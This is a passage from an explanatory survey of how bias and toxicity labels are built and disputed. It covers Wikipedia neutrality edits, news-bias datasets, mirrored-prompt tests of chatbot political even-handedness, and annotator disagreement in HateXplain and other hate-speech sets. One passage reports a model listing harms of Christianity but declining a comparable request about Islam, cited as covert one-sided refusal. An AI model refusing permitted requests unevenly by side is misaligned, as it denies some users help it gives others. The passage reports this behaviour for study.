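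Yet 147 crowdworkers, who didn't know who wrote each version, chose GPT-4's as the more neutral one about 70% of the time. This may be partly because GPT-4 also improved the grammar and style, since the crowdworkers found its version more fluent too. In other cases the model seems to have applied the policy better than the editor. In a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic, the editor changed the claim that it "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", which is stronger, and the corpus labels the result as neutral. One of GPT-4's versions was "claims to treat".

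A developer has to decide whose idea of neutrality the model should learn. Rewarding the model for rewrites that readers prefer would teach it to change more text than Wikipedia's editors do, and those editors would then have more to check. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a more cautious tool, highlights each biased segment and gives a reason alongside its neutral rewrite, so users can see what it flagged and why.

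*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that classifiers fine-tuned on editors' corrections perform well on Wikipedia itself. It warns against using them to compare Wikipedia with other sources without further testing, because their scores may reflect a difference in style. A developer who used one to filter web pages would run the same risk, since a forum post could get a high score for bias mainly because it doesn't sound like an encyclopedia.

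### News sentences labelled by experts

BABE, short for Bias Annotations By Experts, contains 3,700 sentences from American news outlets. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that five trained media experts labelled them and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40. In an earlier study by Lim and colleagues (2020), crowdworkers labelled 966 news sentences for bias and agreed about as often as chance would predict. The experts clearly agreed more than those crowdworkers, but slightly less than the ones who looked for personal attacks on Wikipedia, whose alpha was 0.45.

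Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, examined how much training on these labels improves a classifier. They fine-tuned four small language models on BABE and also tested four models zero-shot, without any labelled examples of bias. The zero-shot models had learned to predict whether one sentence follows from another, so the researchers gave them a news sentence and checked whether they rated "This example is biased" or "This example is not biased" as more likely to follow.

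The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for biased and for unbiased sentences. None of the models had trained on BASIL, a second dataset.

| Model | BABE, fine-tuned | BABE, zero-shot | BASIL, fine-tuned | BASIL, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 0.78 | – | 0.61 | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
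| BART | – | 0.49 | – | 0.24 |

Three of the four zero-shot models were close to chance on BABE. Fahs and colleagues suggest that this is because much of the bias in BABE lies in word choices that leave the factual claim unchanged, so a model trained to check what follows from a claim has little evidence of the bias. They didn't test this explanation. They also tested no models that follow instructions, so the results don't show how well chatbots would do, and they tried only one wording of the hypothesis.

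A score of 0.85 is also less impressive than it looks, because it measures how well the model predicts a single final label for each sentence, and that label doesn't record the experts' disagreements.

The scores fell by 15 to 21 points on BASIL, a set of 300 articles about 100 events, each covered by the New York Times, Fox News and the Huffington Post. Its annotators marked both slanted wording and facts that a reporter had selected or placed to sway the reader. The researchers caution that the datasets differed in topics, definition of bias and unit of annotation, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the drop.

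Labels from Wikipedia haven't clearly helped with news either. Krieger and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on the Wikipedia corpus before fine-tuning it on BABE, and set a record at the time. But when Ghosh and colleagues (2025) retested that model, it scored 0.84, against 0.93 for a carefully tuned RoBERTa without the Wikipedia training. According to Fahs and colleagues, Ghosh's team concluded that the Wikipedia training had made the model give too much weight to politically charged words and miss subtler framing.

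### Twenty-four definitions of bias

To isolate the effect of the definition, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, kept the articles the same and changed only the definition. They chose four kinds of bias and found three ways in which earlier research had defined each:

| Kind of bias | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Definition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
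| Linguistic | loaded word choice | grammar that hides or shifts responsibility | demeaning labels for people |
| Gender | one gender is more visible | stereotyped traits | irrelevant attention to looks or family |
| Political | praise or blame for one side | uneven coverage of each side's problems | pushing one interpretation of events |
| Context | missing facts | uneven treatment of sources | needless emotional detail |

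Each definition had a short and a long version, which makes 24 versions in all. The long ones added explanation and examples without changing the idea. 354 people in the United States each read six articles from a set of 300 and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that each article contained each kind of bias. Each person saw only one definition of each kind, so nobody could compare different definitions of the same kind.

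"Disability benefits were cut by 8%" is linguistically biased under the grammar definition because it omits who made the cut, though it contains no loaded word or demeaning label. Across all the articles, the mean rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under the word-choice definition, 3.40 under the grammar definition and 2.97 under the demeaning-label definition. If a dataset builder counted ratings above the midpoint of 3.5 as biased, the average article would be biased only under the word-choice definition.

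The long versions raised ratings of linguistic bias only slightly, from 3.24 to 3.50, and had no clear effect on ratings of the other kinds. The participants' politics and attitudes to gender also had very little effect, below the limit of 0.1 points that the researchers had set in advance.

The researchers then gave the same task to four language models. This table shows the largest gap between the mean ratings under any two definitions, and the agreement between people who used the same definition:

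| Kind of bias | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Alpha (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Political | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

Reporters unsurprisingly use loaded words more often than slurs, and Wessel and colleagues deliberately made the three definitions as different as they could defend. But the literature calls all three linguistic bias, so two datasets with the same label may contain different things. An individual article's rating depends more on who reads it than on the definition. Two people with the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average, and the choice of definition explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias. The definition does shift the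 average rating of a whole dataset, which could considerably affect a classifier trained on it. The researchers didn't train classifiers on the different sets of ratings, so the size of that effect is unknown.

Political bias was the exception, in that people agreed on it fairly well and rated it similarly under every definition, perhaps because they already had a shared idea of what it was.

The models followed the definitions more literally than people did. Their ratings are therefore more useful to a researcher who wants to measure exactly what the definition describes than to one who wants to know what ordinary readers would call biased. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with Claude's at 0.73 to 0.82, but the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who checked one model labeller against another would overestimate how closely both matched human judgement.

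### Whether a single passage can be neutral

Even with a perfect definition of bias, an annotator who sees only one passage can't see what the writer left out. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, studied bias in text where every statement is true. They took news articles on the same issue from left, center and right outlets and split answers based on each into individual facts. Five annotators, who could also see the other sides' accounts, then judged 594 facts that had appeared on only one side.

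The annotators' agreement was 0.46, compared with near zero for earlier crowd labels. Lai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the comparison with the other accounts. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may come from the statistic. They used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no question, which gives higher values when one answer is rare. When they compared each annotator with the rest of the panel, kappa was about 0.35.

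They also used measurements of this kind to train Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, to prefer answers that repeated fewer of the biased facts. Biased facts fell from 7.9% to 2.6% of the facts in its answers, but the model had mostly learned to include less in them. The answers covered 45% of the neutral and shared facts before training and only 23% afterwards, while the share of each side's biased facts that survived didn't fall at all.

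On Wikipedia, neutrality can depend on a long series of edits. Ashkinaze and colleagues quote Joseph Reagle's observation that Wikipedians understand neutrality less as an end result than as a process. Editors made 142 rewrites of 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology over three years. A label taken from any one of those edits reflects a dispute that editors hadn't yet settled.

Another way to look for political bias in a chatbot is to ask it for the same thing from both sides and compare the answers. A refusal to write a polemic against one party might reflect a reasonable general rule, but it suggests bias if the model readily writes one against the other party.

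### Comparing answers to mirrored prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair requesting the same task from opposing political positions. Another model grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair scores badly. Separate measures count refusals and answers that acknowledge opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

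The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. As with rare toxic comments, these raw percentages are high partly because one verdict applies to most pairs.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can favour a side covertly, through choices that are each defensible and form a pattern only across many answers. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular laws and movements instead.

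Their test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. The model has to argue that each topic is good, bad, right and wrong, in five phrasings, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. A judge model reads both answers in a pair and uses a list of 38 rhetorical techniques to score how evenly they treat the two topics. The researchers call this score Sentiment Consistency. They also score how helpful each answer is, because a model could treat both sides equally by hedging everything. They call the average Helpfulness Consistency, although it doesn't measure whether the two answers are equally helpful. If partial help counts as half, a model that half-helps both sides gets the same score as one that fully helps only the left.

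They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, such as "Tell me how good X is", a judge rewarded helpful answers to requests from either side. The other half were open questions in the form "Tell me about X". For each of these, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one answer with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. The judge placed the new answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two anchors, and the reward was

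r = r_bias(b) × r_help(h)

where b is the position on the scale and h is a helpfulness score. The first factor is highest at the midpoint of 3. Because the two are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer that is useless earns nothing.

During training, the judge scores each answer separately, using a passage label with five categories. It never compares the model's answers to two mirrored prompts with each other, because the anchors provide that comparison.

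GPT-5.5 was the judge for the results in the first two columns of the table. For the last column, Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public set of paired prompts on newer models.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
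| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The training worked well by all three measures, and the improvement on Anthropic's prompts suggests that the model learned more than the format of its training data. But GPT-5.5 scores 90% for even-handedness and 38% for Sentiment Consistency, although both are meant to show whether a model treats the two sides alike. The definition therefore matters as much here as it does for news articles. Instructions alone didn't make a model consistent. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, its Sentiment Consistency rose to 50.8% but its Helpfulness Consistency fell to 52.4%.

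The training also changed preferences it hadn't targeted. The model's stated policy preferences moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that puts a simulated Joe Biden at −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney at +9.5. In forced choices between outcomes for different groups of people, the original model valued lives very unequally by race. Its exchange rates differed from equality by a factor of about 38 on average, and training reduced this to about 3.

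Mirrored prompts avoid the need to define a neutral passage, but someone has to decide which topics mirror each other. Pairing Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel is harmless, but the list also pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, which aren't the same kind of thing. If the evidence against one topic is stronger, an honest model should fail the test on that pair. The midpoint has a similar weakness. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini's left-wing anchors are more extreme than its right-wing ones, the trained model will learn to treat the imbalance as balance. They also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. All the topics come from American and Western politics.

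### The case for scoring one passage at a time

OpenAI has kept to single answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. A grader model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, after checking it for five faults:

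- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Charged liberal questions made the models' answers more biased than charged conservative ones did, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most answers in ordinary use have nothing to do with politics.

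Judging each passage separately can catch a fault that a comparison would miss. If a model flatters every user's politics equally, it treats both sides alike, but each flattering answer is still bad. Most web pages in a pretraining collection also have no counterpart from the other side to compare them with, so a developer who wants to filter or mark them has to judge each one on its own.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from labels on single sentences. Spinde and colleagues showed 470 people 23 news sentences, with the biased ones highlighted for some participants and not for others, and then tested everyone on 23 unmarked sentences about new topics. Those who had seen the experts' labels from BABE agreed more closely with the experts' verdicts on the new sentences than those who had seen no labels, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Labels from a classifier had a similar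 but statistically uncertain effect. Because the test measured agreement with the experts, it can't show that the experts were right. In a second experiment, with 846 people, highlighting the biased phrases worked most reliably, so it may be worth marking words as well as whole sentences when annotators have time.

Wessel and colleagues found that, for three of their four kinds of bias, changing the definition shifted ratings most for articles near the middle of the scale and less for those that were plainly biased or plainly not. They recommend that researchers publish the exact text of their definition and, when a model does the labelling, run it with at least two definitions and report how far the results vary. A developer could go further and remove only the passages labelled biased under every definition used. That would miss much of the subtler slant, but it would remove fewer passages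 merely because of the choice of definition.

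## Hate speech labels when annotators disagree

Annotators who share a definition of hate speech can still disagree about how bad a post has to be to meet it. HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, preserves these disagreements by recording whether each annotator labeled a post hateful, offensive or normal.

### Hateful, offensive or normal

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, searched Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, for posts containing words from lists of abusive terms. They used separate labels for "offensive" and "hateful" posts because some words that are slurs when a stranger uses them are everyday speech among African Americans, and others are common in rap lyrics. A system that treated all such language as hate would flag a lot of ordinary speech.

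Three crowdworkers judged each post, using a definition and several examples. For hateful and offensive posts, workers also highlighted the words that justified the verdict. The researchers had tried out 621 workers on 20 posts each and kept the 253 who classified them accurately, so this was already a fairly like-minded group. The majority's choice became the label:

| Source | Hateful | Offensive | Normal | No majority |
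|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 5,227 | 3,152 | 2,044 | 670 |
| Twitter | 708 | 2,328 | 5,770 | 249 |
| Both | 5,935 | 5,480 | 7,814 | 919 |

The last column contains the posts that all three workers put in different categories. Mathew and colleagues left these out of their analysis, so the remaining data shows less disagreement than there was among the workers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, almost the same as for personal attacks on Wikipedia. Because 88% of the hateful posts came from Gab and the two sites differ so much in style, a classifier could learn part of the distinction between hateful and other posts from style alone.

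In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined annotators' individual votes. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had votes for both hateful and offensive but none for normal. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators set different thresholds for hate.

The boundary between hateful and offensive posts accounts for 43% of the disputes, more than the third it would have if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of categories. But in the other 57%, at least one annotator thought the post was normal. Which disputes matter depends on how a developer uses the labels. If a filter removes both hateful and offensive posts, disagreement over the 405 boundary posts doesn't affect it, because all three annotators chose a category that it removes. The disagreement matters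 when a platform treats the two categories differently, for example by banning hate but tolerating swearing.

Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labeled "offensive", 50.5% of those labeled "hateful" and 35.5% of those labeled "normal". Some of the higher disagreement on offensive posts is expected because "offensive" is the middle category, so a dissenter can rate a post as either more or less severe than the majority did.

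### What a soft label changes

Suppose three of five annotators call a post toxic. Under majority vote the training target is 1, and with a soft label it is 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is the same formula in both cases. For a classifier that gives the post a score of 0.9, the loss under the soft label is

−[0.6 log 0.9 + 0.4 log 0.1] = 0.06 + 0.92 = 0.98

The majority label removes the second term, which leaves −log 0.9, or 0.11. The same calculation for a score of 0.6 completes the table:

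| Classifier's score | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Training on the majority label therefore favours the more confident score, while training on the soft label favours the less confident one. In logistic regression, each adjustment is proportional to the gap between the score and the target. A score of 0.9 is pushed up slightly towards a majority label of 1, a gap of 0.1, but pushed down three times as strongly towards a soft label of 0.6, a gap of 0.3.

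Even when the classifier's score matches the soft label exactly, the loss is 0.67, because no single score can match all the labels when annotators disagree. Some researchers, including Muhumuza and colleagues, subtract this 0.67 and call the remainder the KL divergence, which is 0 for a score of 0.6 and 0.31 for a score of 0.9. The subtraction doesn't affect training, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the classifier's score.

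Both scores are above 0.5, so a classifier using that threshold would flag the post whichever label it learned. At a threshold of 0.7, a classifier that learned the majority label would flag the post, but one that learned the soft label would not. So a developer who switches to soft labels without changing the threshold may remove fewer contested passages.

### Three remedies on the disputed posts

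Soft labels record how many annotators dissented but not which ones. A per-annotator model keeps both. One shared network processes the post, and a separate output for each annotator learns only from that person's labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues compared the three approaches by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, on HateXplain. Their per-annotator version had outputs for the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged these outputs to classify each post. The accuracies below measure agreement with the majority label.

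| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

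With majority labels, accuracy fell by 22 points on disputed posts, a drop that isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 69%. Neither of the other methods recovered the lost accuracy, and the per-annotator model did worse. The researchers conclude that the labels are at fault and that no change in training will fix the problem.

That conclusion is partly right, but the test was hard for the remedies to pass. If two annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the soft label is 0.67 for hateful and 0.33 for offensive. A model that learned this perfectly would still choose "hateful", as would a model that learned the majority label perfectly. Soft labels mainly change how confident a model is, and they helped with that. The average confidence on boundary errors was 0.65, close to the two-thirds that a two-to-one vote would justify.

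The per-annotator model had a different disadvantage, because averaging its 106 outputs gives roughly the opinion of the whole pool, whereas the label came from three particular people. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority views that the separate outputs have learned. Some outputs were also trained on only about 50 examples. The model became less confident when it was wrong, but it labeled only about a quarter of the disputed "offensive" posts correctly.

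The annotators would do only somewhat better on such a test. When a post's three annotators split two to one, one of them picked at random agrees with the majority two times in three, so 67% is a more sensible benchmark than 100%. The model trained on majority labels gave the majority's answer on 58% of disputed posts, the dissenter's on 29%, and a category that none of the three annotators had chosen on about 13%.

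### The same remedies on Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *What Majority Labels Hide* by also measuring how closely a model's scores matched the actual votes. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, and all three agreed on 66% of comments.

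The models trained on majority labels were again much worse on contested comments than on unanimous ones. These models and GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model given only instructions and a few examples, were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones, depending on the model and dialect.

Bazaid and Zubiaga measured a model's distance from the annotators on each comment by doubling the gap between the predicted and actual share who saw sexism. If two of three annotators saw sexism, a score of 0.9 is 0.47 away from the votes and a score of 0.7 is 0.07 away. If all three did, the distances are 0.2 and 0.6. A model that makes all its scores less extreme will therefore move closer to the annotators on contested comments and further from them on clear ones.

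Soft labels had roughly this effect. They reduced the distance on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons and increased it on unanimous ones in six. Accuracy at predicting the majority label barely changed overall. If training on soft labels had enabled the models to distinguish contested comments from the rest, their predictions should have been less confident only on the contested ones. The best model identified contested comments with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.60 for a simple word-counting classifier.

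Per-annotator models did better here than on HateXplain. On average, their predictions were the closest to the votes, and they predicted the majority label as well as the other methods did. Each output was trained on about 1,500 comments, and the model combined only the outputs for the three people who had labelled the comment. Both differences from HateXplain probably helped, though nobody has tested them separately.

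Models with similar overall scores can also make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 on macro-F1, and the better of the two fine-tuned models scored 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments, while the fine-tuned models missed subtler sexism, such as comments that prescribe roles for women. Among 89 harmless comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra got wrong, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, for example that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labeled 23 of those 35 not sexist. Someone with other views on the hijab might agree with the model's labels, so it matters a great deal that the annotators came from the same countries as the commenters.

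### Who does the labelling

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In both, tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, were more likely to have a toxic label. The dialect's correlation with the label "offensive" was 0.42 in one collection, and its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35 in the other.

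Classifiers trained on these labels made the problem worse. One flagged as offensive 46% of the tweets in African American English that the dataset labeled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in English typical of white Americans. The classifier had therefore learned to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness. Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

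The researchers then tested whether annotators would judge differently if they knew more about the author. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the text, a second also learned which dialect the tweet was probably in, and a third had to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

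| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends you |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information clearly reduced the first figure, but only the mention of race clearly reduced the second. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have realised what a hint about race was for and answered so as not to seem prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white. All three groups judged the same words, so the label can't depend on the words alone, though the experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are right.

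A follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), found little evidence that white annotators were responsible for the difference. In its first experiment, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. White and Black annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In a second experiment, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated such posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

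Beliefs mattered most for posts that were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs or swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" The more an annotator agreed with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities, the less racist they rated these posts. The correlation was −0.57, which is large for a study of attitudes. An annotator's race made a much smaller difference, with Black annotators rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59. For posts that merely contained swear words, annotators with traditional values gave higher ratings.

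A team of annotators can therefore look diverse and still lean one way in its ratings, and two teams could disagree about which of two posts is toxic. The researchers found hints of such a lean in Perspective API. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

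### Labels from the targeted group

Some researchers argue that the people a post is about should decide whether it is toxic. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected roughly 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women, and Black and Asian Americans. Three members of the relevant group and three non-members rated each post.

Group members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Non-members were more likely to see harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. Members aren't consistently stricter or more lenient, so a developer can't correct for their absence among annotators by moving the threshold.

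Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels from different people. They tested every version against the members' verdicts on 669 posts:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Non-members | 72.3% |
| Everyone, by majority | 74.9% |
| Members | 75.2% |

Training on members' labels beat training on non-members' labels by about three points, or some 19 posts. It beat training on everyone's labels combined by only about two posts, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from training on labels of any kind. The test also favours the model trained on members' labels, since members supplied the answers used for scoring. Using members' answers is easier to defend here than elsewhere, because annotators were asked to judge whether a post would be toxic to the group, which non-members can only guess.

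Existing tools did poorly by the members' standard. Perspective API agreed with them on 58.6% of posts. About 40% of the dataset is toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would have done about as well. But the posts were machine-written, and for 4,302 of them another model had invented a conversation around the statement, so real posts might give different results. Suvarna and colleagues also caution that a group's average hides the range of views within it.

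Muhumuza and colleagues recommend also hiring annotators from the targeted communities, but acknowledge that these annotators would have to read abuse aimed at themselves for hours. They call for fair pay, content warnings, mental-health support and the freedom to decline. Asking community members to do this work is probably most justified for reclaimed slurs and coded insults, because outsiders may not know what the words mean to the community.

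### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Before preserving a dissenting vote, a developer would want to know that it isn't a mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement and suggests a remedy for each. If annotators misunderstood the task, they need better training. If the rule is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite it. If people hold different values, better instructions won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide how to accommodate those differences.

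To find out which cause was responsible, the researchers inferred each annotator's own rule from that person's labels. A language model first listed features of each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject. A second program then searched for combinations of these features that predicted when a given annotator would label a conversation "unsafe". This produced a short list of readable rules, which the researchers compared with rules learned from experts' labels.

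They applied this to 350 chatbot conversations, each labeled by 123 people who were supposed to judge only the chatbot's final answer. Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked an answer as unsafe because the user had said something vile, even when the chatbot responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered these answers safe, but the rule was unclear because the instructions didn't cover them.

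The researchers also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied with friendly remarks about nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators tended to accept it. The disagreement may reflect a difference in values, or a gap in the instructions that could be filled by a rule about how chatbots should respond to false claims. Oesterling and colleagues concede that these explanations are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Their method can identify which groups disagree and what they disagree about, but it can't determine the reason.

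The evidence on mistakes in HateXplain is mixed. Muhumuza and colleagues checked whether annotators who disagreed on whether a text was hateful or offensive had noticed the same words. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that either had highlighted. This overlap was above one half for 58% of the disagreeing pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the overlap was no lower for disagreeing pairs than for pairs who agreed.

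So most of the dissenters had probably read the post, though they may not have thought about it. Slurs are obvious enough that a careless worker would highlight them as readily as a careful one. The researchers accept that with three annotators per post, they can't rule out that a lone dissenter misread it.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed 597 test posts on which the researchers' own classifier had disagreed with HateXplain's label. They judged 335 of the labels, or 17% of the whole test set, to be problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that insulted an identity group and "hateful" labels on posts with no clear target. The review covered only labels that counted against the classifier, and two more opinions don't prove that a contested label is wrong. Still, the results suggest that some of HateXplain's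 noise is bad labelling, which methods for preserving annotator disagreement should not retain.

Bazaid and Zubiaga have better evidence that their annotators differed in values or thresholds. They hid 450 clear-cut comments among the others, and every annotator labeled at least 95% of them correctly. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain why one Moroccan annotator called 33% of all comments sexist and another called 55% sexist.

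A third approach is to ask the annotators. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators described what toxic Reddit comments implied and about whom, then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. Depending on the question, answers differed because of outright mistakes in 2% to 21% of comments. In up to 34%, the answers differed but were all correct. For instance, one comment about an earthquake in Turkey implied both that Turks had suffered harm and that their president had behaved badly, and annotators had recorded different implications. Most of the remaining differences came from defensible readings of the text. The review included only comments that all three annotators considered toxic, so these figures don't measure how often mistakes cause disagreement about whether a comment is toxic.

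### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance how to interpret disagreement between annotators. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one written rule even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinion and the dataset keeps every answer.

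Röttger and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 60 annotators and 200 tweets. One group of 20 said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. A second group applied detailed guidelines, and a third received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

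Giving annotators a short definition worked no better than giving them none. Those who received it also disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their own opinion, so they had probably fallen back on their personal views. Labels may therefore not follow the definition in a dataset's documentation.

The best argument for prescriptive labelling is that a moderation system has to make definite decisions. A platform with a content policy needs a classifier that applies the policy, not the average opinion of a few crowdworkers. Disagreement also becomes useful for quality control, because it means either that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. The rule is also in writing, so people outside the company can read it and object, whereas a majority vote among annotators who follow their instincts applies an unwritten rule.

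In prescriptive labelling, whoever chooses the rule may ignore the people it affects. Guidelines also can't cover every post, even when they run to 300 pages, as Facebook's did in 2021, so annotators still have to use some personal judgement.

Descriptive labelling is better for learning what people think. It can show which posts nearly everyone condemns, which divide opinion, and whether opinion divides by age, politics or country. Developers can then see whose views a model's output matches, which they can't do if only the majority label is kept. But Röttger and colleagues point out that representing a population's views on a single post would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators, so three crowdworkers are too few. Descriptive data also has no correct answers against which to check for mistakes.

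HateXplain falls between the two approaches. Its annotators had definitions and examples and had passed a test, which suggests that the researchers wanted one standard. But the annotators disagreed on about half the posts, and majority vote settled each dispute without anyone deciding what the standard should be. A developer who needs a single standard could first collect opinions to find the contested cases, then write a rule for those cases and have annotators apply it.

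Muhumuza and colleagues propose instead replacing the hateful and offensive categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement at the boundary. It might, but annotators can still disagree about where a post belongs on the scale. Suvarna and colleagues used a five-point scale, and their alphas ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight groups, no better on the whole than HateXplain's. Muhumuza and colleagues also suggest sending contested posts to human reviewers when a model is unsure. That would be sensible if models identified which posts were contested, but those in the Arabic study mostly didn't.

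### Choosing a jury

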